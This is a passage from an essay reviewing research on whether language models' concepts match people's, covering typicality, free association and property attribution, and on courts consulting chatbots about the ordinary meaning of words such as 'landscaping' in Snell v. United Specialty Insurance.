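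Some features of the design could have lowered the correlation artificially. The people answered in German and the models in English, but a second experiment with different words and categories gave a similar result, with a correlation of at most 0.33, compared with 0.91 for humans. Ten lists of four also provide little data about any one noun. If noise were the main problem, though, the models would also correlate poorly with each other, and they correlated considerably better with each other than with people. Recoding three models' answers by hand changed the correlation by only about 0.01.

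The same models did much better in a third experiment, where Chlapanis and colleagues asked them directly to rate how strongly 751 nouns relate to 14 things such as colour, emotion and morality. The best average correlation with people's ratings was 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.89, and larger models generally did better. So recent models' ratings largely match people's on which words relate to emotion, but emotions come up less often in the models' free associations.

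Neither experiment had a model judge whether a concept applies to a particular case. Someone who associates justice with the word "law" rather than with a feeling of anger may still recognise an unjust verdict. The free lists are good evidence that models' associations with a concept aren't human-like, but almost no evidence about whether models apply the concept correctly.

### Toasters and coffee makers

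Knowing what a thing does is closer to competence. He, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *XCOMPS*, tested whether models can tell which of two things has a given property, in 17 languages. A toaster heats food, for example, and the test contrasts it with four other things:

- a coffee maker, which belongs to the same broad category
- a refrigerator, which shares other properties with it
- a kettle, which people tend to mention in similar contexts
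- a wren, which has nothing to do with it.

The researchers tested three versions of Llama 3.1, each with 8 billion parameters. The models did well with the wren and noticeably worse with the other three. As with contrast sets, a model that has only learned that toasters and food go together can reject the wren, but it needs to know something more specific about toasters to reject the kettle.

He and colleagues measured this in three ways. They asked the model which thing had the property, compared the probabilities it gave to the two sentences, and trained a small classifier to tell true sentences from false ones using the model's internal state. The version of Llama with extra training in following instructions gave better answers when asked, but did hardly any better on the other two measures. The extra training apparently made it better at the task without adding much to its knowledge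 of the things it was asked about.

Scores also fell in some languages with less training text, such as Hungarian and Catalan. A person who knows what a toaster does knows it in every language she speaks, so a model that attributes the property correctly in English but not in Hungarian lacks robustness. Part of the difference may come from the translations, which GPT-4o produced and people corrected. Some of the contrasts are also debatable. For example, someone who makes instant soup with a kettle might say that it heats food.

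### Why the results seem to disagree

In the same year that Suresh and colleagues denied that models have a coherent conceptual structure, *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization* (Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard, 2023) concluded that larger models organise concepts more like people do. The two findings don't contradict each other, because Christiansen and colleagues compared models' word vectors with vectors from Wikidata, a public database of facts, rather than with people's judgements. They fitted one set of vectors to the other and checked whether each word landed near its counterpart. For the best model, the counterpart was among the 50 nearest of 4,000 candidates for more than 60% of words, compared with about 1% by chance. Wikidata records that penguins are birds but not that they are atypical ones, so a model could match it perfectly without capturing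 typicality.

The other results differ for similar reasons. Vectors and answers provide different evidence, because a model may answer correctly using information that doesn't appear as closeness between two vectors, and its vectors may contain information that it doesn't use in its answers. The task also matters, since models that can identify which words people associate with emotion often don't mention emotion unprompted. Some measures are also more demanding than others. For example, separating birds from furniture is much easier than ranking twenty birds by typicality. Together, the studies suggest that models get broad categories right, do fairly well when asked to rate a specific property, and match people least in fine distinctions and free association.

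Newer models have closed part of the gap with people. On direct ratings, GPT-4 came closer to people than GPT-3.5, and the best 2026 model fell only 0.13 short of the human ceiling in the experiment by Chlapanis and colleagues. On free association, there is no sign that larger models do better. The other results don't support conclusions about current models, because GPT-3 is six years old, the Llama models in *XCOMPS* are small, and the work on typicality left out the leading commercial models. Researchers could easily ask one of those models to rate how typical each of Rosch's items is, but her ratings have been in print for half a century and may be in the training data, so new items would make a better test.

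### Ordinary meaning in court

A mismatch in typicality or association matters when someone consults a model to find out how people use a word, though it is harmless for many other purposes. Courts, for example, often have to decide what an undefined word in a statute or contract means to ordinary speakers, and a model consulted on that question should apply the word as those speakers would. If hardly anyone would call a pram a vehicle, a model that calls it one gives the court bad evidence of ordinary meaning, even if it offers clever reasons.

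In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), Judge Newsom proposed that courts use language models as an aid alongside dictionaries when interpreting everyday words, though not as a substitute for judges. James Snell, a landscaper, had installed a ground-level trampoline in a client's garden. After a child was injured on it, Snell's insurer refused to cover him, and the parties disputed whether the installation was "landscaping". The court decided the case on another ground, but Newsom wrote separately about asking chatbots, which answered that it was. He argued that models learn from a vast amount of everyday writing and that anyone can consult them cheaply. He also admitted that their answers sometimes contain fabrications, that their training data omits speech that never reaches the internet, and that a lawyer could try different prompts until one produced a convenient answer.

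The trampoline shows why typicality matters in law. It is surely not typical landscaping, but it could still be landscaping, just as a penguin is an atypical bird but still a bird. A court has to decide whether a word's ordinary meaning covers everything people would accept under it or only what they normally have in mind when they use it, and even close agreement between models and people wouldn't settle that. A chatbot may answer either question if the prompt doesn't specify which one is meant.

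Critics have mostly objected that models' answers are unstable. Purushothama and colleagues reported in 2025 that changing the format of a question about ordinary meaning could lead a model to a completely different conclusion, and that models' answers correlated only weakly or moderately with people's. Jonathan Choi also found that answers depended heavily on the phrasing of the prompt and the choice of model. Waldon and colleagues object that chatbots are commercial products whose design makes it easy for judges to rely on them inappropriately. Chatbots are also trained on people's preferences, so their answers aren't simply samples of how people write.

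Newsom anticipated part of this. Later in 2024, in a case about whether a robber had "physically restrained" someone by pointing a gun at him, he asked three models the question ten times each. The answers varied in wording but had a common core, and he thought some variation was to be expected, since people don't all speak alike either. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects identical answers, but it doesn't address verdicts that reverse when the question changes format, because a lawyer could then choose the format that gives the verdict they want.

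But people's survey answers also depend on how a question is worded. To find out whether the instability comes from the model or the word, researchers would have to reword the question for people in the same ways and see whether their answers shift as much. If they do, "landscaping" may have no settled ordinary meaning for such a case, and a model's varying answers would accurately reflect that. The narrow spread of models' answers is more worrying for this use, because a court needs to know when ordinary speakers are split, and a model that gives the majority's answer every time hides the split. A shared bias would be even harder to notice. In the earlier comparison on what is reasonable in law, models leaned towards governments and corporations, which makes them poorly suited to interpreting an insurance policy.

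At present, a model's answer seems useful to a judge mainly as a suggestion to check, for example by surveying people about the word. A survey costs more than asking a model, but it measures ordinary usage directly, whereas a judge's own sense of a word reflects only one person's usage.

### Deciding a case

A judge who has settled what "landscaping" means still has to decide whether the insurer must pay. The policy may have exclusions, a statute may override one of its terms, and an earlier decision may bind the court. Few people outside the law could say how these fit together, so their average answer isn't the right standard. The parties want whoever decides, human or machine, to be competent with the relevant legal concepts.

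In 2025, Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme tested models on 500 questions of this kind, drawn from real cases. Each question gave the facts and the arguments on both sides, and asked which side should win. Leading models of the time sometimes gave different answers to exactly the same question, even at a temperature of zero. The cases were hard enough that good lawyers might disagree, so either answer could have been defensible. But someone whose claim succeeds in one run and fails in the next still has good reason to complain.

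Human-likeness and competence are harder to separate when a legal concept is also an everyday one. Whether a driver was careless or a customer consented depends partly on what people generally expect of each other, and a court that ignored those expectations would be applying a different concept. A model that helps decide such a case needs to predict how people would judge it and identify when a statute or precedent requires a different answer. A court would therefore need the model to be good both at reporting how others use a concept and at applying that concept to the case.
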